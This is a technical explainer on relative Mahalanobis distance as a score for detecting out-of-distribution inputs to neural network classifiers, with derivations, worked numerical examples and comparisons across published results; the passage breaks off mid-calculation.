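# Relative Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection

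## Out-of-distribution detection and the Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is a score for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising inputs to a neural network that do not come from the same source as its training data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) proposed RMD as a correction to the Mahalanobis distance, an older score that measures how far an input lies from the training data once the network has turned the input into a list of numbers. RMD subtracts from this score a second distance, measured from the input to a broader reference distribution.

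### Why a classifier needs a detector

An image classifier with ten classes returns one of those ten even when the image shows another kind of object or random static, and its confidence can still be high. That confidence comes from the softmax, the last step of the classifier, which turns one raw number per class into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns a small lead in the raw numbers into a large lead in probability. They warn that a medical model could confidently diagnose a case it should have flagged for a doctor.

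A detector flags inputs that look OOD. As formulated in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely shared benchmark, a scoring function scores how OOD each input looks, and the detector rejects the input if its score reaches a threshold. Whoever runs the system decides what happens after a rejection. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) mentions calling in a human, switching to a safe state or declining to predict.

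Some detectors require changes to the network's training. Post-hoc detectors use the trained network unchanged. They run the input through it, compute a score from some of the values it produces along the way, and compare the score with the threshold. According to Müller and Hein, practitioners mostly choose post-hoc detectors because the best models owe their quality to pretraining on very large datasets, some of them not public, and few users can repeat that training. These detectors usually compute the score from the output of the layer just before the classifying layer. This output is the input's feature vector z, which has D entries. In a ResNet with 34 layers, a common image network, D is 512.

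### Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

OOD inputs are generally harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Far-OOD inputs differ plainly from it in both content and style. The standard example is a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object such as airplanes, birds and trucks, and tested on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Near-OOD inputs are similar to the training data. The standard example is a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in a hundred other classes, and tested on CIFAR-10. Researchers write this as "CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10", with the training set first.

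Zhang and colleagues justify the grouping by content, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both show specific objects, whereas digits, textures and landscapes differ from them in both meaning and low-level image statistics. ImageNet has a thousand very diverse categories, and they could not find a clear division by meaning, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. *Near-OOD* on ImageNet therefore means something closer to "hard for the detectors of 2023". *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows both conventions, so near-OOD results on CIFAR and ImageNet do not measure quite the same thing.

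### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mainly compare detectors by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

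Suppose twenty in-distribution inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four OOD inputs have scores of 12.5, 18.5, 24 and 31. Pairing each OOD input with each in-distribution input gives 80 pairs. The OOD input has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 70 of them, so the AUROC is 87.5%. A threshold between 19 and 20 accepts nineteen of the in-distribution inputs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50% even though the AUROC is fairly high.

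Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so neither would change if the top OOD input had scored 3,100 instead of 31. Published tables don't all define FPR95 the same way. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, the detector would have to catch all four OOD inputs, and it would reject eight of the twenty in-distribution inputs, or 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

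The usual baseline is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. A low MSP is treated as a sign that the input is OOD. The MSP tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, although it is misleading if taken at face value. *RankOOD* (2025) lists near-OOD AUROCs for MSP of about 88% for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and 80% for those trained on CIFAR-100.

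### From the z-score to the covariance matrix

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced his distance in 1936, prompted by the problem of comparing skulls by their measurements. The one-dimensional case is the familiar z-score. If a measurement has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, a value of 16 lies three standard deviations out. Squaring gives

(x − μ)² / σ² = (16 − 10)² / 4 = 9.

With several uncorrelated measurements one can add up the squared z-scores. Correlation spoils this. Long skulls tend to be wide as well, so a skull that is both long and wide is no great surprise, while one that is long and narrow is, and a plain sum of squared z-scores treats the two alike. The covariance matrix Σ holds the missing information: the variance of each measurement on its diagonal, and off the diagonal how each pair varies together. Dividing by the variance becomes multiplying by the inverse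 of this matrix:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The original Mahalanobis distance is the square root of this quantity, but papers on OOD detection generally omit the root and use the name Mahalanobis distance (MD) for the squared form.

Take two features with mean zero, variance 5 each and covariance 4. Inverting the matrix and multiplying out gives

MD(x, y) = (5x² − 8xy + 5y²) / 9.

The points (3, 3) and (3, −3) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, about 4.24. Their Mahalanobis distances are

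- for (3, 3): (45 − 72 + 45) / 9 = 2
- for (3, −3): (45 + 72 + 45) / 9 = 18

The first point follows the trend of the data and the second goes against it. Checking the features one at a time would not reveal this difference, because every coordinate of both points is only 1.34 standard deviations from its mean.

If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, MD also has a reading in terms of probability. The logarithm of the Gaussian density at z is

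log p(z) = −½ MD(z) − ½ log det Σ − (D/2) log 2π,

and the last two terms do not depend on z. So MD is −2 log p(z) plus a constant. The distances of the two points differ by 16, their log-densities by 8, and the Gaussian is about 3,000 times denser at (3, 3) than at (3, −3). Because AUROC and FPR95 look only at order, a detector that ranks inputs by MD to one Gaussian and a detector that ranks them by how improbable they are under it get identical results.

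### The detector of Lee and colleagues

Lee et al. (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features of a trained classifier in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The basic method works as follows.

1. Run the whole training set through the network and record the feature vector of each input.
2. For each class k, average the feature vectors of its members. This gives the class mean μₖ.
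3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the remainders together.
4. For a new input, compute its feature vector z and its distance to each class, MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).
5. Take the smallest of these distances as the score, and reject the input if the score exceeds the threshold.

The minimum is there because an ordinary picture of a truck ought to be close to the other trucks and has no reason to be close to the birds. An input is suspicious only when it is far from every class. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result a confidence score; without the sign, a higher value means more OOD.)

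Step 3 looks odd at first, since nothing obliges the trucks to vary in the same way as the birds. As Müller and Hein point out, the shared matrix is the average of the separate class covariances, weighted by class size. Lee and colleagues defend it with an argument from the softmax. Suppose each class is a Gaussian with its own mean and the common covariance Σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given z is proportional to the share of class k in the data times exp(−½ MDₖ(z)), and the exponent expands to

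−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

The first, quadratic term is the same for all classes, so it cancels. The remaining terms are linear in z and have the form of a softmax layer with weights Σ⁻¹μₖ. If each class had a different covariance, the quadratic term would not cancel and the expression would no longer have this form.

This proves rather little about the features themselves. Gaussian classes with a common covariance lead to a softmax, but a softmax can also be used on features with many other distributions, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As further evidence, they report that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest MD was about as accurate as the softmax itself. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, nevertheless call the shared covariance implausible for real networks.

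Sharing one covariance matrix across classes also has a practical benefit, which Ren and colleagues describe as avoiding "under-fitting errors". CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix for 512 features, estimated from 500 vectors, cannot have full rank, so it has no inverse and the distance is undefined. Subtracting each class's mean from its vectors and pooling all hundred classes gives 50,000 vectors for estimating the same matrix. Sharing also keeps the classes comparable. With separate matrices, the term log det Σ would differ between classes, so the class with the smallest distance might not be the one with the highest density.

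### What later users kept

The original paper added two refinements. Input perturbation shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the distance to the closest class, then measures the distance again. Layer combination computes MD at several depths of the network and adds up the results with learned weights. Lee and colleagues tested each on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs. They report the percentage of OOD inputs that the detector catches, so the FPR95 values below are 100% minus their figures.

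| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| MD, last features only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| MD with input perturbation | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| MD with layer combination | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| MD with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

On these figures the refinements account for more of the gain than the distance does, yet later users mostly dropped them. The problem is their settings, which Lee and colleagues chose using a sample of 1,000 images from each pair of datasets, including the OOD set. Someone who deploys a detector rarely knows in advance what sort of unfamiliar input will arrive. They also tried tuning without OOD images, using training-type images altered to fool the network instead. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC then fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. Zhang and colleagues count Lee and colleagues' paper among those that tuned on test samples, which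 they blame for over-optimistic results.

According to Müller and Hein, the field moved to using only the last features, and the version of MD that Ren and colleagues set out to correct has neither refinement. Combining layers can still help. In one of the medical-imaging benchmarks of *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), it reached an average near-OOD AUROC of 91.8%, against 63.2% for MD on the last layer. This result is consistent with Lee and colleagues' suggestion that earlier layers carry more input-specific detail, but it does not establish the cause.

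### MD as a sum over directions

Every covariance matrix comes with a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. Write λ_d for the variance along direction d and l_d for the coordinate of z − μ in that direction. Then

MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D.

Each term is a squared z-score, so the matrix formula is a sum of squared z-scores measured along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. In the two-feature example, the eigenvectors lie along the two diagonals, with variances 9 and 1. Each point lies on one of the diagonals and has a squared coordinate of 18 along it. The point (3, 3) is on the diagonal with variance 9, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 18/9 = 2. The point (3, −3) is on the diagonal with variance 1, so its squared distance is 18/1 = 18.

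Dividing by the variance gives great weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether these directions account for the detector's performance, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as OOD inputs. The nine directions with the largest variance, which hold about 70% of the total variance, gave an AUROC of 88.1% by themselves. The other 503 gave 94.1%, as good as all 512 together at 93.9%. Euclidean distance, which ignores variance, gave 89.3%. The low-variance directions are nearly useless for telling the classes apart. In a companion test that did not first subtract the class means, a classifier restricted to directions 10 to 512 got 20.5% of images right, compared with 94.1% for one restricted to the first nine.

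Much of plain MD's performance on this test therefore comes from features that the classifier barely uses. But images of house numbers are far-OOD, and the same hundreds of small-variance terms hurt detection when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data.

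## Why plain Mahalanobis distance misses inputs that resemble the training data

Ren and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of directions MD sums over. Each term in the sum is a squared z-score. Dividing by the variance puts all directions on the same scale, so each term averages 1 for in-distribution inputs, and directions along which the classes differ get no more weight than the rest. Suppose that near-OOD inputs differ from the training data in a few directions and resemble it in all the others. Those other directions add the same amount on average to the scores of near-OOD and in-distribution inputs, but the amount varies randomly from one input to the next. With hundreds of such directions, this variation can exceed the difference in score that comes from the few directions in which near-OOD inputs stand out.

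The sum hurts detection because it varies from input to input, not because it is large. Adding 1,000 to every score would not change the order of the inputs, so the AUROC would stay the same. If the features are Gaussian, each squared z-score has variance 2, so the sum of D independent ones has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). The noise therefore grows with the square root of the number of directions, while the average difference in score between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs stays the same.

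### A simulation with one useful direction

Ren and colleagues illustrated the argument with artificial data. Each point has 1,024 independent Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two training classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first feature and zero in the rest. The OOD points form two groups with means of −3 and +3 in the first feature, and they follow the same distribution as the training data in the other 1,023. The training set has 10,000 points per class, and the test compares 200 in-distribution points with 200 OOD points. The main version uses the raw numbers as the feature vector, without a network.

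The first feature alone separates the two sets almost perfectly. Along it, an OOD point lies on average 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, while in-distribution points rarely lie more than four standard deviations away. But MD also includes the other 1,023 features, and we can calculate how they affect the AUROC.

For in-distribution points, MD has mean 1,024 and standard deviation √2,048, or about 45. For an OOD point, the first term is

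(8 + e)² = 64 + 16e + e²,

where e is a random number from a standard Gaussian. This term has mean 65 and variance 256 + 2 = 258. The remaining features add 1,023 to the mean and 2,046 to the variance. The OOD distances therefore have mean 1,088 and variance 2,304, which is a standard deviation of 48.

The two averages are 64 apart, and each set spreads by 45 or more around its own. Sums of so many terms are close to Gaussian, so the probability that a random OOD point scores higher than a random in-distribution point is

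AUROC ≈ Φ(64 / √(2,048 + 2,304)) = Φ(0.97) ≈ 83.4%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below x. Ren and colleagues report 83.13%. With 200 test points on each side, chance alone moves an AUROC of this size by about two percentage points, so the agreement is as close as one could expect. FPR95 looks worse: a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution points also accepts about 60% of the OOD points.

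For any number of features D, the same steps give Φ(64 / √(4D + 256)). The table keeps the first feature fixed and varies only the number of uninformative features.

| Features | In-distribution MD (mean ± SD) | OOD MD (mean ± SD) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 74 ± 17 | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 ± 45 | 1,088 ± 48 | 83.4% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 ± 141 | 10,064 ± 142 | 62.5% |

Ren and colleagues also trained simple one-layer networks to tell the two classes apart and computed MD from the networks' features. The distances of in-distribution and OOD points again overlapped heavily. RMD separated the points perfectly in both versions.

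The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show that real features are like this, because 1,023 of its 1,024 features are uninformative by design. It also gives every direction the same variance within a class, so it can't test the claim that matters for trained classifiers, which is that the uninformative directions of a real network are the ones with small variance.

### The features of a real classifier

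Ren and colleagues examined real features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. They sorted the eigenvectors of Σ by variance and compared the average squared z-score of the two sets along each one. The OOD images had clearly higher averages in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but the averages were about the same in all the later directions. Summing the squared z-scores over all directions gave an AUROC of 74.98%.

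From this they conjecture that the first 120 directions are discriminative features, with different meanings for different classes, and that the rest are "common features" shared by both datasets. But the measurement shows only that the averages coincide in the later directions. It doesn't show whether those directions encode content common to both datasets, such as lighting or texture, or nothing in particular. The dilution argument doesn't depend on which is true, because the later directions add noise either way.

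The number 120 roughly fits the conjecture. A hundred class means can differ along at most 99 independent directions, so if the classes differ mostly where the variance is large, the useful part of the sum should end somewhere around that number. But Σ measures the spread of images around their own class mean, and its definition doesn't require the directions of large spread within classes to be the ones that separate the classes. If they coincide in a trained network, that is a result of training.

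Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed the marginal Mahalanobis distance, a version of MD that ignores the class labels and fits a single Gaussian to all the training data. They found it as effective as the original in most of their tests. In another test of the conjecture, Ren and colleagues tried this version on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 52.88%, close to chance.

Dilution should cause this kind of drop. A single Gaussian fitted to all classes has a larger variance in the discriminative directions, where the class means differ, so the z-scores shrink in those directions but not in the shared ones. In the simulation, the variance of the first feature would rise from 0.0625 to 1.0625. The first term of an OOD point would then average about 8.5 instead of 65, and the AUROC would fall to about 55%.

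The reverse pairing, with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, fits less well. The single Gaussian still reached 83.81%, against 88.49% for ordinary MD. Ten class means can differ along at most nine directions. If the OOD images differed from the training data only along those directions, the single Gaussian, which gives less weight to them, should have done much worse. In this network, the CIFAR-100 images probably also differ from the training data in directions that do not separate the classes.

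### Keeping only some of the directions

If most directions add only noise, one could leave them out. Kamoi and Kobayashi had already defined a score that does this, the partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums the squared z-scores over a subset of the eigenvectors. The subset is usually either the d eigenvectors with the largest variance or all the others.

Ren and colleagues computed the partial sum on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 for every possible number of directions, d. As they added directions, starting with those of largest variance, the AUROC rose to a peak of 79.72% at 76 directions, then declined towards the 75% of the full sum. Leaving out the later directions therefore raised the AUROC by almost five percentage points. When they instead removed the largest-variance directions and kept the rest, the AUROC fell. Both results are what we would expect from dilution.

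The 79.72% peak is a best case, because finding it required searching all values of d on the test data, including the OOD images. Someone who has to fix d before seeing any unfamiliar inputs can match it only by luck. RMD has no such parameter to choose, and it reached 81.08% in the same comparison.

Plain MD falls 25 points short of perfect separation on this pair of datasets, and discarding the uninformative directions recovers only five or six of them. Dilution therefore explains at most part of why MD misses near-OOD inputs.

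In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test with house numbers, by contrast, the directions that Ren and colleagues would discard were the ones that worked best.

| Directions in the sum | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers (far-OOD) | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance only | 88.1% (9 directions) | 79.7% (76 directions, the best choice) |
| All | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Smallest variance only | 94.1% (503 directions) | below 75%, falling as more of the largest are removed |

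According to Kamoi and Kobayashi, the low-variance directions help because the training images' features barely vary in these directions, so even a small shift along them in images from another source produces large z-scores.

The two accounts use the same formula and differ only on how OOD inputs behave in the small-variance directions. If OOD inputs have even slightly larger squared z-scores on average in each of those directions, the directions are useful together, because the excesses add up in proportion to the number of directions while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose there are 503 independent Gaussian directions in which the squared z-scores average 1.15 for OOD inputs and 1 for in-distribution inputs. The two distributions would overlap almost completely in any single direction, but the sum over all 503 would have an AUROC of about 94%. If the average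 were 1 for both kinds of input, the 503 directions would add only noise.

It is therefore consistent to say that small-variance directions help detect house numbers but hurt detection of CIFAR-10 images. The low-level differences that make house numbers far-OOD could plausibly shift the features slightly in almost every direction, while CIFAR-10 images may cause no such shift in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, and the two experiments also used different networks and training sets.

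### Which directions matter in other networks

Later work has not settled the disagreement. *MaRS* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. More than 90% of the residuals' variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. Relative to the in-distribution variance, OOD inputs deviated on average 1.64 times more in the remaining low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones. This favours Kamoi and Kobayashi, but the dilution argument depends on how much the deviations vary between inputs, which a ratio of averages does not measure.

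MD can also miss an OOD input that differs from the training data mainly along high-variance directions, because even a large shift along them may produce only a small z-score. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis for why detectors like MD miss some artefacts (marks or objects in an image that were absent from the training data). If an artefact's colour shifts the features mainly along high-variance directions, MD gives that shift little weight. Dropping the small-variance directions would then remove some noise but leave the signal weak.

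Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) make the most direct comparison in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They measured detection in a range of large pretrained image networks, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, using only the first K directions and then only the last K. Some networks came close to their best result with few directions, while others needed most of them. One vision transformer, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, did best with mainly the low-variance directions, so those directions are not just noise for that network.

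Janiak and colleagues also found that large average differences between in-distribution and OOD inputs along many directions did not guarantee good detection. A BEiTv2 network fine-tuned on the standard thousand ImageNet classes had larger differences than its counterpart fine-tuned on the bigger dataset, yet it detected OOD inputs no better and sometimes worse. This agrees with the more general part of the dilution argument, that the usefulness of an average difference depends on its size relative to the random variation around it. A plot of averages like the one for CIFAR-100 therefore cannot by itself show how well a detector will work.

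Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much irrelevant directions hurt MD on ImageNet. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers on three OOD sets, which contained images from unfamiliar categories, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. For each pairing of model and OOD set, they computed the main directions of variation from in-distribution and OOD features together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose whichever number gave the highest AUROC. MD improved by more than ten percentage points on average. That is about twice the gain from the partial distance on CIFAR-100, but this method used more information from the OOD data, since the OOD features influenced the directions as well as how many were kept.

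The directions selected for one OOD set did not carry over to others. For one of the vision transformers, the best 32 directions for detecting unfamiliar categories made MD considerably worse at detecting textures and the plant and animal photographs. Li and colleagues see this as a basic limit on feature-based detectors, including RMD, because one cannot tell from the training data alone which directions a future OOD input will affect. Their evidence against any fixed choice of directions is strong, but it is weaker against reweighting them, since a score can improve on plain MD without finding the best directions for every OOD set.

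They also looked for errors that no choice of directions could remove. For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on both in-distribution and OOD feature vectors, then tested it on new ones. Even after training on OOD examples, the classifier could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from the in-distribution data. In the vision transformers, irrelevant directions explained almost all of the gap between MD and this classifier, but not the errors the classifier itself made.

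Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and used pictures of dogs as the OOD inputs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and most of the dogs lay among the cats in feature space. MD detected them with an AUROC of 53.7%. Removing noisy directions cannot fix this, because the network never learned the features that would separate dogs from cats.

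## How relative Mahalanobis distance is defined and what the subtraction cancels

RMD cannot supply features that the network never learned, but it can reduce the random variation from directions that do not separate the classes. Ren and colleagues fit one more Gaussian to the training features, this time ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z), with MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

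The vector μ₀ is the mean of all the training feature vectors, and Σ₀ is their covariance around that mean. Together they define the pooled reference Gaussian, which Kamoi and Kobayashi used by itself in the marginal Mahalanobis distance. An input's score is its smallest RMDₖ over the classes.

MD₀ does not depend on the class, so subtracting it never changes which class is nearest. It does change how inputs rank by score, because MD₀ differs between inputs. Suppose two equally common classes have means (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the two features are uncorrelated with variance 1 within each class. Only the first feature separates the classes. Over both classes combined, the first feature has variance 1 + 4 = 5 and the second still has variance 1.

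| Input | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (2, 5) | 25 | 25.8 | −0.8 |
| (6, 0) | 16 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

By MD, the input (2, 5) is the most unusual of the three. By RMD, it looks as ordinary as the class mean, and only (6, 0) stands out. RMD is therefore better than MD here if large values of the second feature are just noise, but worse if they indicate an unfamiliar input.

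### Computing the score

The procedure extends the one for plain MD by a second mean and a second covariance matrix.

1. Compute the class means μₖ and the shared within-class covariance Σ from the training features, as for MD.
2. Ignore the labels and compute the overall mean μ₀ and the pooled covariance Σ₀.
3. Invert both covariance matrices, or factorise them, which serves the same purpose and is numerically safer.
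4. For a new input, compute the feature vector z, its distance MDₖ(z) to every class and its distance MD₀(z) to the pooled reference.
5. Subtract MD₀(z) from the smallest MDₖ(z). Reject the input if the result reaches the threshold.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) report in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* that memory and the time to score an input grow with D², where D is the number of features, and that the one-off matrix computation grows with D³. For a vision transformer with 768 features, each matrix has about 590,000 entries. RMD requires roughly twice as much matrix computation as MD, but this is still little compared with the computation needed to run the network.

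### A difference that can be negative

The word "relative" might suggest dividing MDₖ by MD₀, but RMD is a difference. The two are not interchangeable, because

MDₖ / MD₀ = 1 + RMDₖ / MD₀,

and MD₀ still contains all the shared directions. In the example, the ratio is 0 for (2, 0) and 0.97 for (2, 5), so the shared feature would still affect the score. RMD does correspond to a ratio of probability densities, whose logarithm is a difference.

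Negative RMD scores are normal. On the training set, MD₀ and the distance from an example to its own class both average exactly D, so the RMD of training examples to their own class averages zero, whatever the distribution of the features. Taking the minimum over classes can lower this average but not raise it. New in-distribution inputs usually score slightly higher than training examples because the means and covariances were fitted to the training set. The threshold has to be set from the scores of in-distribution inputs, since zero has no special significance.

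RMD is also not a metric, despite its name. A metric is never negative and is zero only between a point and itself. In the example, RMD is −0.8 at the class mean and lower still at some other points.

Published formulas differ in sign. Ren and colleagues negate the minimum over classes to get a confidence score. Linderman and colleagues get the same score by subtracting in the other order and taking the maximum over classes.

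### Why the shared directions cancel

Ren and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that the class Gaussians and the pooled Gaussian are approximately equal along non-discriminative directions, so their contributions cancel. With a pooled reference, it follows from the definitions that the cancellation is exact.

The deviation of a training vector in class k from the overall mean has two parts:

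z − μ₀ = (z − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ₀).

To get Σ₀, multiply this vector by its own transpose and average over the training set. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean sum to zero within that class. The first part gives Σ. The second gives the between-class covariance B, the average of (μₖ − μ₀)(μₖ − μ₀)ᵀ with each class weighted by its size. Hence

Σ₀ = Σ + B.

Janiak and colleagues define the three matrices with these same weights. The identity follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any labelled data, Gaussian or not.

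B is built from the K vectors μₖ − μ₀, one for each class. These vectors sum to zero when weighted by class size, so any one of them can be computed from the others. B therefore has rank at most K − 1, which means the class means differ along at most K − 1 independent directions.

Next, choose coordinates that make both matrices simple. Rescaling the feature space by Σ^(−1/2) turns Σ into the identity matrix. A rotation can then make B diagonal, and it leaves the identity matrix as it was. Neither step affects MD, because the covariance changes along with the coordinates. The diagonal entries of B are now βⱼ, the variance of the class means along direction j in units of the variance within classes. With the origin at μ₀, write yⱼ for the coordinates of the input and mₖⱼ for those of the mean of class k. Direction j then contributes

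(yⱼ − mₖⱼ)² to MDₖ and yⱼ² / (1 + βⱼ) to MD₀.

If βⱼ = 0, the class means do not vary along that direction, so every mₖⱼ is zero. Both contributions then equal yⱼ², so they cancel for every input, familiar or not, and not just on average. This also removes the noise from that direction.

If βⱼ is positive, the difference is

(yⱼ − mₖⱼ)² − yⱼ² / (1 + βⱼ) = [βⱼ / (1 + βⱼ)] yⱼ² − 2 mₖⱼ yⱼ + mₖⱼ².

The subtraction changes only the quadratic term, reducing its weight from 1 to βⱼ/(1 + βⱼ). This weight is about 0.94 when βⱼ is 16, 0.5 when βⱼ is 1 and 0.2 when βⱼ is 0.25. RMD therefore removes the directions in which the class means coincide and reduces the influence of those in which they differ only slightly.

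Linderman and colleagues come close to this derivation. They transform the features so that Σ₀ becomes the identity and Σ becomes diagonal, and they note that this leaves RMD unchanged. In their coordinates, the within-class variance along direction j is 1/(1 + βⱼ), so a direction cancels when that variance is 1. But they use the transformation to prepare the features for their own models, not to explain RMD.

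If the features are Gaussian within each class, we can estimate how much the subtraction reduces the noise in the score. Along a direction that survives the subtraction, the variance of the score within a class, averaged over the classes, is 2 − 2/(1 + βⱼ)², which is always below 2. The score's standard deviation within a class is therefore at most about √(2(K − 1)), compared with √(2D) for MD. With 512 features, this is a reduction from 32 to at most about 4 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 14 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

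RMD weights each direction by βⱼ, which compares the spread of the class means with the spread within classes, while the partial Mahalanobis distance selects directions by their within-class variance alone. In RMD, a direction with very little within-class variance keeps nearly all its weight if the class means differ along it by several times the within-class spread.

### The directions that remain

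The directions that remain after the subtraction are those of Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for telling groups apart. LDA finds the directions in which the group means spread most widely relative to the spread within groups, and βⱼ is that ratio. For K classes, there are at most K − 1 such directions.

LDA assumes Gaussian classes with a common covariance. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) points out that the detector of Lee and colleagues fits this model to a network's features. If the classes are equally common, LDA assigns a point to the class with the smallest MDₖ. *On the trace ratio method and Fisher's discriminant analysis* (2022) gives an equivalent rule, which projects the point onto Fisher's directions and picks the class with the nearest projected mean. The other directions add the same amount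 to every MDₖ, so they don't affect which class is chosen.

The extra directions therefore do not make classification worse. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) notes that when the features outnumber the classes, projecting these directions out loses no information for classification. *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction* (2024) extends this to the distributions themselves. It proves that if K classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, a subspace of K − 1 dimensions preserves the full Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of classes. This divergence measures how easily two distributions can be told apart.

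A detector, however, uses the size of the smallest distance as well as the identity of the nearest class. MD splits into a distance within Fisher's subspace and a distance outside it, and the outside part contributes to the score even though it does not affect which class is nearest. RMD removes that part. The theorems about LDA do not show that removing it is right for detection, because they concern only differences between the training classes. An unfamiliar input may differ from all the training classes in a direction along which they do not differ from each other, and *WDiscOOD* (2023) found that a detector using only the directions outside the subspace was competitive.

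A system therefore needs to store only each input's projection onto the directions that the subtraction does not cancel. For CIFAR-10 with 512 features, nine numbers per input are enough to compute RMD exactly.

### The pooled covariance as a new class

Suppose the classes are a sample from a larger population of classes, with means that vary around μ₀ with covariance B. An input from an unseen class then has covariance Σ + B, because its class mean is unknown and the input also deviates from that mean with covariance Σ. MD₀ therefore measures how well the input would fit as a member of a new class.

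Linderman and colleagues work this out with a Dirichlet process mixture model, a Bayesian model that always leaves some probability for a new cluster. They show that the odds of an input belonging to an existing class closely track RMD when the classes share a covariance, are large, and have means spread widely relative to the variation within classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they set the prior covariance of the class means to the covariance observed among them. The model's density for a new class then has covariance Σ + B, apart from differences in how the classes are weighted. Its AUROCs were nearly identical to those of RMD.

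| Training set and test | RMD | Mixture model with shared covariance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 89.83% | 89.83% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 92.42% | 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.17% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 82.97% | 82.98% |

This agreement is what the identity predicts. It does not show that new classes in practice resemble draws from the population of training classes.

### The simulation with one useful direction

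The simulation by Ren and colleagues has two classes and 1,024 features, so exactly one direction remains after the subtraction. If we treat the means and variances as known, that direction is the first feature. Its variance is 0.0625 within classes and 1.0625 when the labels are ignored, and β is 1/0.0625 = 16.

For an in-distribution point, the first feature lies e standard deviations from its class mean, where e is again a standard Gaussian number. The other 1,023 features cancel, which leaves

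RMD = e² − (1 + 0.25e)² / 1.0625.

This has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. For an OOD point,

RMD = (8 + e)² − (3 + 0.25e)² / 1.0625,

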